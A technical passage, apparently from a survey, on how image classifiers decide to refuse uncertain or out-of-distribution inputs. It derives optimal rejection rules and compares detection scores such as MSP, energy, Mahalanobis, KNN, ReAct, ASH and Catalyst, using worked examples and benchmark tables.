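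to the cost, while refusing $x$ contributes $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Only the factor $1 - P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$ depends on the label, so if the system accepts $x$, it should choose the most probable class. It should refuse $x$ when accepting costs more than refusing. Dividing both sides of that comparison by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule: refuse when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Bigl(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

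If $p_{\text{in}}(x) = 0$, the input cannot be a known one, so refusing it costs nothing and the system should always do so.

Older rules for the two separate problems are special cases. If accepting unknown inputs costs nothing, then $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ and the density ratio disappears:

$$1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) > \frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1 - c_{\text{in}}}$$

This is Chow's rule, after C. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and refusals. It refuses an input when the probability of the most likely class, which is the classifier's confidence, falls below a fixed value. If misclassifying known inputs costs nothing, then $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$ and confidence disappears instead:

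$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1 - c_{\text{in}}}$$

This is density-ratio rejection, the best rule for OOD detection alone.

### Three worked decisions

If $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, the penalty for misclassifying a known input is 0.7. An input with a confidence of 0.95 and a density ratio of 0.1 then has a score of $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.055$, which is below 0.1, so the system accepts it. The table compares this input with two others. Its last two columns show the results of Chow's rule and density-ratio rejection with the same $c_{\text{in}}$, which sets both limits to 0.111.

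| Input | Confidence | Density ratio | Joint rule | Chow's rule | Density ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.055, accept | accept | accept |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.235, refuse | accept | refuse |
| C | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.16, refuse | refuse | accept |

No confidence threshold can reproduce the joint rule's decisions, because A and B have the same confidence but the joint rule treats them differently. A threshold on the density ratio fails too, because A and C have the same ratio.

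With these penalties, the joint rule accepts an input of confidence 1 if its density ratio is at most 0.5. The limit drops to 0.325 at a confidence of 0.95 and to 0.15 at 0.9. Below a confidence of about 0.857, the rule refuses every input, however typical it is of the known data.

The prices hide how common unknown inputs are. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, make this explicit. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs is unknown, and a misclassified known input costs 1, their rule refuses when

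$$\Bigl(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Bigr) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \varepsilon_1$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the cost of refusing a known input, $\varepsilon_2$ of answering an unknown one and $\varepsilon_3$ of refusing an unknown one. Suppose these are 0.1, 1 and 0. If half of all inputs are unknown, input B scores $0.05 + 1 = 1.05$, and the system refuses it. If only 1% are unknown, B scores about 0.06 and the system accepts it. The decision changes when unknown inputs make up roughly 5% of the total, so two operators with the same model and the same costs may be right to treat the same photograph differently.

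Franc, Prusa and Paplham also tried objectives without penalties. One limits the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts, and another requires a minimum share of known inputs among those it accepts. Both lead to the same kind of rule, which adds the probability of an error to a multiple of the density ratio to get a single score. In a synthetic example, they required a system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. A method with one score misclassified 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted, while a method that combined two scores misclassified 13.3%. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.88, so the difference didn't show up in that metric.

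### When the best rule refuses confident answers

Narasimhan and colleagues also show that high confidence can be misleading even when the unknown inputs come from a single, well-defined class. Their example is an open-set problem in which only that class is missing from the training data.

The earlier classifier for dogs, cats and horses has no class for bicycles. The table gives made-up probabilities for two photographs when bicycles are included. The last column is the confidence of a perfect three-class classifier, which divides each animal's probability by the total for the three animals.

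| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Bicycle | Three-class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Photo 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

Photo 1 is probably a bicycle, but if it does show an animal, that animal is almost certainly a dog. Dividing the 0.09 probability of "dog" by the 0.10 probability of any animal gives a confidence of 0.90. Photo 2 certainly shows an animal, yet its confidence is only 0.60. If half of all inputs are unknown and both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, the best rule refuses an input when the probability of "bicycle" exceeds 0.5. This rule refuses photo 1 and accepts photo 2, whereas any confidence threshold that refuses photo 1 also refuses photo 2.

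With $t$ as the limit on the probability of the missing class, the rule can also take this form:

$$\text{refuse} \iff \max_{y} P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) \ge \frac{1}{1 - t}\,\max_{y} P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

where both maxima run over the known classes. Narasimhan and colleagues call this the opposite of an ordinary confidence threshold, because the system refuses when confidence is *high*. But the cut-off on the right changes with every input. It is 0.18 for photo 1 and 1.2 for photo 2, which no confidence can reach. The result therefore doesn't mean that a system should generally distrust confident answers.

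It also rests on the restrictive assumptions that only one class is missing, that the known classes look the same in use as in training and keep their relative frequencies, and that $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$. The last assumption means that misclassifying a known input carries no penalty.

In the extreme case, all the known classes are equally likely for every input. A three-class classifier then has a confidence of one third whether the chance of an unknown object, such as a bicycle, is 1% or 99%, so a confidence threshold has to accept everything or refuse everything. Narasimhan and colleagues use this case to prove that every fixed confidence threshold disagrees with the best rule on some distribution of inputs. A threshold on the highest logit can fail too, because the logit also contains no information about the unknown inputs. The proof shows that a confidence threshold isn't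 guaranteed to match the best rule, but not that it usually fails. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified known inputs still refused 57% of unknown ones on average.

### SIRC

The joint rule needs the true class probabilities and the true density ratio, which developers don't know. In practice, they substitute the classifier's softmax output for the class probabilities and a detection score for the density ratio.

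Xia and Bouganis proposed a way to combine two such scores before Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best rule. They call it SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. The score $S_1$ is a measure of confidence with a maximum of $S_1^{\max}$, and $S_2$ is a score that tends to be lower for unknown inputs:

$$\text{SIRC}(x) = -\bigl(S_1^{\max} - S_1(x)\bigr)\Bigl(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2(x) - a)}\Bigr)$$

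SIRC sets $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on known data and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation, so tuning needs no unknown inputs. For an input with mean $S_2$, the second factor is $1 + e^{-3} \approx 1.05$, and SIRC hardly differs from confidence alone. For an input five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is about 8.4, so a confidence of 0.95 gives the same SIRC score as a confidence of about 0.60 at the mean.

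This design is meant to find more unknown inputs without getting worse at finding errors on known ones. Xia and Bouganis tested it with ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of *correctly classified* known inputs, so the figures below are not comparable with the usual FPR95. Energy is a score computed from the logits, and Residual measures how much of an embedding lies outside the directions in which the training data mostly vary. ViM adds the two.

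| Score | Misclassified known inputs accepted | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC (confidence, Residual) | 52% | 35% |
| SIRC (softmax entropy, Residual) | 54% | 30% |

Energy and ViM accept fewer unknown inputs than confidence does, but far more misclassified known inputs. SIRC with confidence and Residual matches Energy on unknown inputs and accepts no more misclassified known inputs than confidence alone.

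Whether Energy is still better than confidence depends on the mix of inputs. The classifier got 19% of known inputs wrong. Energy therefore accepts about 3.4 more errors than confidence for every 100 known inputs, and about 8 fewer for every 100 unknown inputs. If both mistakes are equally bad, Energy is better at these thresholds only when unknown inputs make up more than roughly 30% of the total. Xia and Bouganis found a similar crossover when they varied the mix. Confidence alone was best when errors on known inputs accounted for most of the harm, and SIRC improved on it most consistently elsewhere.

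SIRC also works well when its second score is bad. On frames from colonoscopy videos, Residual was worse than guessing. Adding it to Energy, as ViM does, raised the share of unknown inputs accepted from 14% to 45%. Combining it with softmax entropy in SIRC raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

### The linear rule in two scores

SIRC multiplies its two parts, while the joint rule adds them. An input with a confidence of exactly 1 always gets SIRC's highest score, however unusual it looks, because the first factor is zero. The joint rule can still refuse such an input if the density ratio is large enough. This is why Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, argue that SIRC cannot be optimal when its two scores are accurate. Their own rule accepts an input when

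$$\Bigl(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Bigr) + \frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}_{\min}}{1 - \alpha}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \le \lambda$$

Here $\text{TPR}_{\min}$ is the smallest share of known inputs that the operator will allow the system to accept, and $\alpha$ is the relative penalty for accepting unknown ones. The boundary between acceptance and refusal is a straight line when the probability of an error is plotted against the density ratio. The operator can set $\lambda$ using known data alone, without estimating how common unknown inputs are.

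The density ratio is harder to obtain. Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm trained only on known data is guaranteed to get close to the best SCOD rule, however much data it has. The same training data are compatible with many kinds of unknown input, which may require different rules. Detectors that use only known data must therefore assume something, explicitly or implicitly, about what unknown inputs look like.

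Their method, POSCOD, instead collects an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs, such as a deployed system might record. It trains a second classifier to tell this mixture from the original known data, and converts the classifier's output into an estimate of the density ratio. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the table shows the area, in per cent, under the curve of joint cost against the share of known inputs accepted. Lower is better. The middle columns use GradNorm and ReAct, scores computed without unknown data. GradNorm combines the softmax output with the size of the embedding.

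| Unknown images | Confidence | SIRC with GradNorm | Linear with ReAct | SIRC with POSCOD ratio | Linear with POSCOD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 16.99 | 17.85 | 14.27 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 12.96 | 13.37 | 12.67 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 7.70 | 6.76 | 8.02 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 10.24 | 8.62 | 10.50 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 9.80 | 8.77 | 9.75 | 6.48 |

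With a learned density ratio, the linear rule performs much better on every dataset. With ordinary detection scores, neither way of combining them is consistently better, and SIRC outperforms the linear rule on the two near-OOD sets. So most of the improvement comes from a better estimate of the density ratio, which the linear rule can use.

POSCOD trained on up to half of the unknown images in each dataset and was tested on the rest, so it had already seen the kind of unknown input it had to refuse. A deployed system may not have that advantage. SIRC's default settings also explain part of the gap. In a separate comparison, Franc, Paplham and Prusa learned the ratio from clean unknown images and tuned both rules on the test data, which nobody can do in practice. SIRC's result on SSB-hard improved from 13.24 to 6.59, against 5.88 for the linear rule, and SIRC was very slightly ahead on NINCO.

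Narasimhan and colleagues got similar results when they put estimates into their rule. They prove that the errors in the two estimates limit how much worse their rule can do than the best rule, so a poor estimate of the density ratio can cancel out the benefit of the right formula. On ImageNet, their rule with the Residual score beat SIRC with the same score on five of eight unknown datasets and lost on three. When they estimated the ratio from the size of the embedding instead, their rule did worse than plain confidence on all eight. In tests with CIFAR-100, the version trained with unknown inputs often did worse than the versions trained on known data alone if the unknown inputs in the test came from a different source.

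### Is refusing a misclassified known input a mistake?

Researchers disagree about how to count a known input that a system refuses but would have misclassified. It counts as a false alarm under the standard measures of OOD detection, since it belongs to a known class. Xia and Bouganis count it as a success, because the purpose of refusing inputs is to avoid acting on bad predictions.

Which detector looks better depends on whether refusing a known input that the classifier would have got wrong counts as an error. In a ResNet-50 experiment, the confidence threshold refuses about 13% of all known inputs and the Energy threshold about 10%, so Energy looks better if every such refusal counts as a false alarm. However, the classifier would have got about 70% of the known inputs refused by confidence wrong, compared with just under 60% for Energy. Accuracy on accepted known inputs is about 89%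 with confidence and 85% with Energy.

Xia and Bouganis describe, but don't share, the view that the two kinds of refusal should be kept apart because they have different causes. Some uncertainty comes from the input itself, as when a blurred photograph could show either a dog or a cat, and more training data will not remove it. Other uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data can reduce. On this view, only the second kind should indicate that an input is unknown, so a detector that reacts to both is less reliable at identifying unknown inputs.

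Refusing a known input also carries a penalty when the classifier would have been wrong, because someone still has to deal with the input. The 2023 formulation by Franc, Prusa and Paplham and the joint rule of Narasimhan and colleagues both assign the same penalty to refusing any known input, whether or not the classifier would have labeled it correctly. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.1 for refusing a known input and 0.7 for misclassifying it, so refusing an input that would have been misclassified reduces the total penalty by 0.6. In pure OOD detection, misclassification has no penalty, so the same refusal increases the total by 0.1.

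The right way of counting depends on what happens after a refusal. If every refused input goes to the same reviewer, who can easily label an ambiguous dog or set aside a bicycle, there is little reason to distinguish them. The distinction matters more if a developer also uses refusals to decide which new classes to add, because blurred dogs among them would be misleading. A system with two scores can serve both purposes. In the worked example, 0.2 of input B's score of 0.235 came from the density ratio, while 0.14 of input C's 0.16 came from low confidence. The system refuses both, but it can record B as a possible new class and C as a hard case of an old one.

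## Detection scores computed from an already trained network

Most developers replace the density ratio in the joint rule with a score from a classifier they already have. A post-hoc detector computes this score from numbers the network already produces, such as the logits or the embedding. The weights don't change, so every input keeps its label, and the detector can reduce accuracy only by refusing known inputs. In the ImageNet-1K benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labels 76.2% of known images correctly with every post-hoc score.

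Some detectors alter the embedding and run the last layer again. The system's labels stay the same only if it takes them from the original run.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

MSP relies on a network usually being less confident about unknown inputs than about known ones, though its confidence in the unknown ones can still be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave a classifier of handwritten digits images of random noise, and its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 90 because the classifier was even more confident about most real digits.

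The assumption fails when many classes are similar. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes is given an image of a dog that could belong to any of five breeds. It assigns each of the five a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0, so its highest probability is 0.20. An unknown object that produces a single logit of 6, with zeros elsewhere, gets a higher score of 0.29. The maximum logit, $S_{\text{max}}(x) = z_{\max}$, ranks the two correctly, with 10 for the dog and 6 for the unknown object.

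*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a detection score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, its average AUROC was 90.2, against 90.1 for the maximum softmax probability. With the 365 scene categories of Places365 as the known classes, it raised the average from 76.0 to 85.8. Much of that gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 72 to 98 on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61 to 64 on photographs of scenes from other categories.

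The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy so that it is low for known inputs, and use its negative as the detection score:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The result is never far from the maximum logit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the bounds

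$$z_{\max} < S_{\text{energy}}(x) \le z_{\max} + T \log K$$

so with a thousand classes and $T = 1$, the two scores differ by at most 6.9.

### What the size of the logits adds

Two inputs with the logits (10, 5, 5) and (6, 1, 1) have the same softmax probabilities, 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, because the second set of logits is the first with 4 subtracted from each. Their energy scores, 10.013 and 6.013, differ by exactly 4. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. This is −0.013 for both inputs because the subtraction cancels the shift of 4, which is the only difference between them.

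In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but their energy scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

The extra 4 is useful if the network responds weakly to anything that lacks the features of its known classes. Training gives some reason to expect this. The usual loss for an input with the correct class $y$ is

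$$-\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

A small step that reduces this loss raises $z_y$ in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit $z_j$ in proportion to $p_j$. These changes sum to zero, but they raise the energy score once the correct class is the most probable. Training therefore tends to raise the scores of known inputs.

The loss does not push down the scores of unknown inputs, though, so they may rise too. Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy score by that amount without changing the loss. Ordinary training therefore does not enforce the alignment that Liu and colleagues describe between energy and the density of the known data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) says only that energy and density would "ideally" match.

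Energy is misleading when an unknown input produces large logits. If (10, 5, 5) came from the bicycle and (6, 1, 1) from a faint photograph of a dog, energy would rank them in the wrong order, and MSP would score them equally. Energy can also fail when many logits are moderately high. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unknown inputs tend to have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. Suppose a known input has one logit of 10 and 999 of 0, and an unknown input has one of 8 and 999 of 3. Both energy scores are about 10.04, because the many 3s make up for the lower maximum. MSP separates the two easily, at 0.96 and 0.13. The paper's score, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest one, which gives 10 and 5. Like MSP, LogitGap cannot separate (10, 5, 5) from (6, 1, 1),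 since the gap is 5 in both.

The early results for energy were mixed as well. On six sets of unknown images, switching from MSP to energy lowered the average FPR95 of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised its average AUROC only from 90.9 to 91.9. On textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5 to 85.2.

### Rising confidence far from the training data

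*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a common type of network makes predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs that are extreme enough. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

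Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. If the logits are $(2\alpha, \alpha, 0)$, for example, the highest probability is 0.67 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 3$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

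Replacing MSP with energy doesn't necessarily help. In this example the energy score climbs from 2.4 to 20, so the input looks more and more familiar. If the logits were $(-\alpha, -2\alpha, -3\alpha)$, the softmax probabilities would be the same as before, but the energy score would eventually fall below the threshold and the detector would refuse the input. Whether the score rises or falls depends on the network's weights.

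The theorem implies that this kind of network doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the training data. It doesn't imply that every strange photograph gets a confident label, because real pixel values have a limited range and so no camera can produce an arbitrarily large $\alpha$.

### Why the density of the inputs is a poor score

Another approach is to model the known inputs directly, without a classifier. A generative model learns a probability density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ over images, and the detector refuses any image with a low density, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods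 to handwritten digits than to clothing.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to differences in how much the images vary. House-number images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and with variance 1 for known images and 0.25 for unknown ones. Even if the model has learned the known distribution perfectly, the log-likelihood of an unknown image is higher by 0.375 per value on average, or 1,152 in total. The log-likelihood of known images has a standard deviation of only about 39, so practically every unknown image has a higher likelihood than every known one.

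The image whose values are all zero has the highest density, yet it is a uniform grey square that the known distribution would almost never produce. In high dimensions, typical samples lie far from the point of highest density. Researchers have therefore proposed refusing inputs whose likelihood is either much higher or much lower than is usual for known data.

Other explanations concern what the models learn. Serrà and colleagues (2020) found that simple images, which compress into fewer bytes, get higher likelihoods whatever they show. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that normalizing flows, one type of generative model, mostly learn the relations between neighbouring pixels, and these relations are much the same in photographs of house numbers and photographs of dogs. These accounts are compatible because an image's likelihood combines contributions from thousands of pixels,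 and the object's class affects only a small part of the total.

Even a perfect model of the known data can rank inputs wrongly. The best rule for OOD detection uses the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ alone gives the same ranking only if unknown inputs are spread evenly over all possible images, which house numbers are not. This also weakens the theoretical case for the energy score. A classifier whose energy score matched the pixel density exactly could still rank house numbers above dogs, so any practical advantage must come from the features the classifier has learned. Zhang and colleagues left generative detectors out of their benchmark, noting that none had yet worked at ImageNet scale and that they were generally less competitive.

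### Distances between embeddings

Distance scores measure how far an input's embedding $h(x)$ lies from the embeddings of the training data. The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarises the training data by the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how embeddings vary around their class mean:

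$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(h(x) - \mu_c\bigr)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(h(x) - \mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives deviations more weight in directions where known inputs vary little. An embedding 2 units from the mean scores −1 if the deviation is in a direction with variance 4, and −16 if it is in a direction with variance 0.25.

The formula assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues say only that the embeddings "might" be normal, and justify the assumption by pointing out that such distributions give class probabilities exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well with embeddings that have many other distributions.

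Their detector did very well at first, but the formula was only part of the reason. These are results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknown inputs:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% |
| with altered inputs | 7.7% |
| with several layers | 8.6% |
| with both | 3.6% |

The detector alters each input image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separated known from unknown images better in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Combining layers requires a weight for each layer, and Lee and colleagues fitted these weights on validation data. Zhang and colleagues count this paper among those that chose such settings using test data. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the version with several layers had an AUROC of 67.5 on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, compared with 74.3 for the plain version and 85.2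 for MSP.

The length of the embeddings seems to have caused much of the trouble on ImageNet. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared the original score with a version that first scales every embedding to the same length. On ImageNet, the scaled version was the best of all the scores tested in 34% of cases, and the original was the best in 6%. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also reports good detection with Mahalanobis distance on length-normalised features from several layers.

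The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales the embedding to length 1, giving $\hat{h}(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and finds the $k$-th closest of the scaled training embeddings, $\hat{h}_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\bigl\lVert \hat{h}(x) - \hat{h}_{(k)} \bigr\rVert$$

The KNN score still assumes that distance in the embedding space reflects similarity to the known data. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image can make an unknown input look familiar. If $k$ is larger than the number of training images in a rare class, the $k$ nearest neighbours must include images from other classes, and the detector is likely to refuse valid examples of the rare class. Scaling the embedding also discards its length. On the extreme images of Hein and colleagues, the embedding eventually grows in a fixed direction, so the KNN score levels off while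 the Mahalanobis score keeps falling.

KNN needs the training embeddings at run time. Embeddings for 1.2 million ImageNet images, with 2,048 numbers each, take up about 10 gigabytes at standard precision. Zhang and colleagues list KNN among the scores that can take far longer to compute than simple scores such as MSP, and warn that the stored embeddings could expose private training data. KNN also depends on how the network was trained. *GEODE* (2026) describes a training method that makes logit scores work well but KNN perform very poorly.

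The Gram score (Sastry and Oore, 2020) compares patterns of activity within a network's layers with those seen in training. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each channel, and each channel responds to a particular feature. If $F$ is the matrix of these values, with one row per channel, the entries of the Gram matrix $G = FF^{\top}$ measure how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. For every predicted class, the detector stores the smallest and largest value of each entry on the training data. When a new input has values outside the stored range for its predicted class, each one lowers the input's score. The method relies on unknown inputs producing unusual combinations of features, so a near-OOD object made of familiar parts and textures can stay within every range. The ranges also depend on the most extreme training images, so a few odd images can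 make the ranges too wide to be useful.

### Activation shaping

Activation shaping corrects the embedding before computing energy. ReAct is based on the observation that unknown inputs sometimes produce abnormally large values in a few units. It caps every value at a limit $c$, which the developer sets at a chosen percentile of the values for known inputs, and recomputes the logits with the last layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$:

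$$\bar{h}_i(x) = \min\bigl(h_i(x), c\bigr), \qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{\bar{z}_j}, \quad \bar{z} = W\bar{h}(x) + b$$

Suppose that the logit for "dog" is the sum of four units. An image of a dog produces the values (2, 2, 1, 1) and an image of a bicycle produces (9, 1, 0, 0), so the bicycle gets the higher "dog" logit, 10 against 6. Capping each unit at 2.5 leaves the dog's logit at 6 and lowers the bicycle's to 3.5.

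ASH and SCALE look at how concentrated the activity is. Let $Q$ be the sum of all values in the embedding and $Q_p$ the sum of those above a chosen percentile $p$. SCALE multiplies the whole embedding by a factor that depends on their ratio:

$$h'(x) = h(x)\, e^{Q/Q_p}$$

The best-known version of ASH uses the same factor but also sets all values below the percentile to zero. Both methods assume that known inputs activate the units more evenly, which gives them a larger ratio. If $Q_p$ covers the top half of the units, the ratio is 1.5 for the dog and 1 for the bicycle. SCALE then multiplies their logits by about 4.5 and 2.7, giving 26.9 and 27.2, which removes nearly all of the bicycle's advantage.

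How well these methods work depends heavily on the type of network. ReAct and ASH both perform much worse on transformers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc scores suit only the convolutional networks they were designed for. One likely reason is that transformer embeddings contain negative values, unlike ResNet embeddings, and a ratio of sums means little when positive and negative values cancel out.

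### How the scores compare

Zhang and colleagues computed most of these scores on the same networks. The table gives the AUROC, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD inputs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
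| Gram | 58.7 / 71.7 | 61.7 / 79.7 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On ImageNet, the size of the logits helps detect far-OOD inputs, where energy is about four points better than MSP. It doesn't help on near-OOD inputs, presumably because an animal of an unlisted species produces much the same response as a listed one. Even ASH is only about two points better than MSP on near-OOD inputs. *BootOOD* (2025) describes the same plateau across several benchmarks and attributes it to similar classes overlapping in the embeddings, which makes them hard to separate with any formula applied afterwards.

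More recent work has continued to improve on far-OOD inputs. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, use information that most networks discard just before the embedding. A convolutional network computes the embedding by averaging each channel over all positions in the image. Catalyst goes back to the grid and takes a statistic $f_i$ for each of the $n$ channels, such as its maximum, caps it at $c$, adds up the results, and multiplies an existing score by the sum:

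$$\gamma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\bigl(f_i(x), c\bigr), \qquad S^{*}(x) = \gamma(x)\, S(x)$$

A channel that responds strongly in one small spot and a channel that responds weakly everywhere can have the same average, but they have different maxima. The table gives average FPR95 over six unknown datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
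|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| Energy | 35.5% | 57.5% |
| ReAct | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| ASH | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| SCALE | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Catalyst (maximum) with ReAct | 13.2% | 17.6% |

Catalyst also works with distance scores, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the FPR95 of KNN from 31.0% to 15.6%. The gain was marginal when the unknown inputs were CIFAR-100 images, the near-OOD case. Hassan and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and say adapting the method to transformers would take substantial work.

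The two tables give conflicting results for ASH. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues found it much worse than MSP on far-OOD inputs, while Hassan and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.0 for ASH and 91.3 for MSP. The two groups trained their own networks, tuned the scores differently and used different unknown images. Hassan and colleagues avoided OpenOOD because it leaves out several difficult datasets and tunes detectors on unknown images. But their CIFAR-10 average includes a set of resized images that Zhang and colleagues had rejected for visible artefacts. Their ImageNet average includes Places365 and Textures, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had found many known objects in the commonly used test versions of both. A lead of a few points on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a score will do better on another network.

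Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on small and medium-sized image datasets to find out whether embeddings can show which score will work. They counted only correctly classified known inputs, so that no score got credit for refusing misclassified ones. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were usually among the best scores for near-OOD inputs. Scores based on the embedding's direction or its distance from the boundaries between classes became more competitive for more distant inputs. On fine-tuned pretrained transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an embedding falls outside the directions in which the training data vary.

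These differences were associated with neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class cluster tightly around their mean and the last layer's weights align with those means. Scores that compare an embedding with class means did better when collapse was strong. The ranking of the scores also tended to be similar across networks with similar degrees of collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that this link may not be causal, because they measured collapse in finished networks and did not vary it directly.

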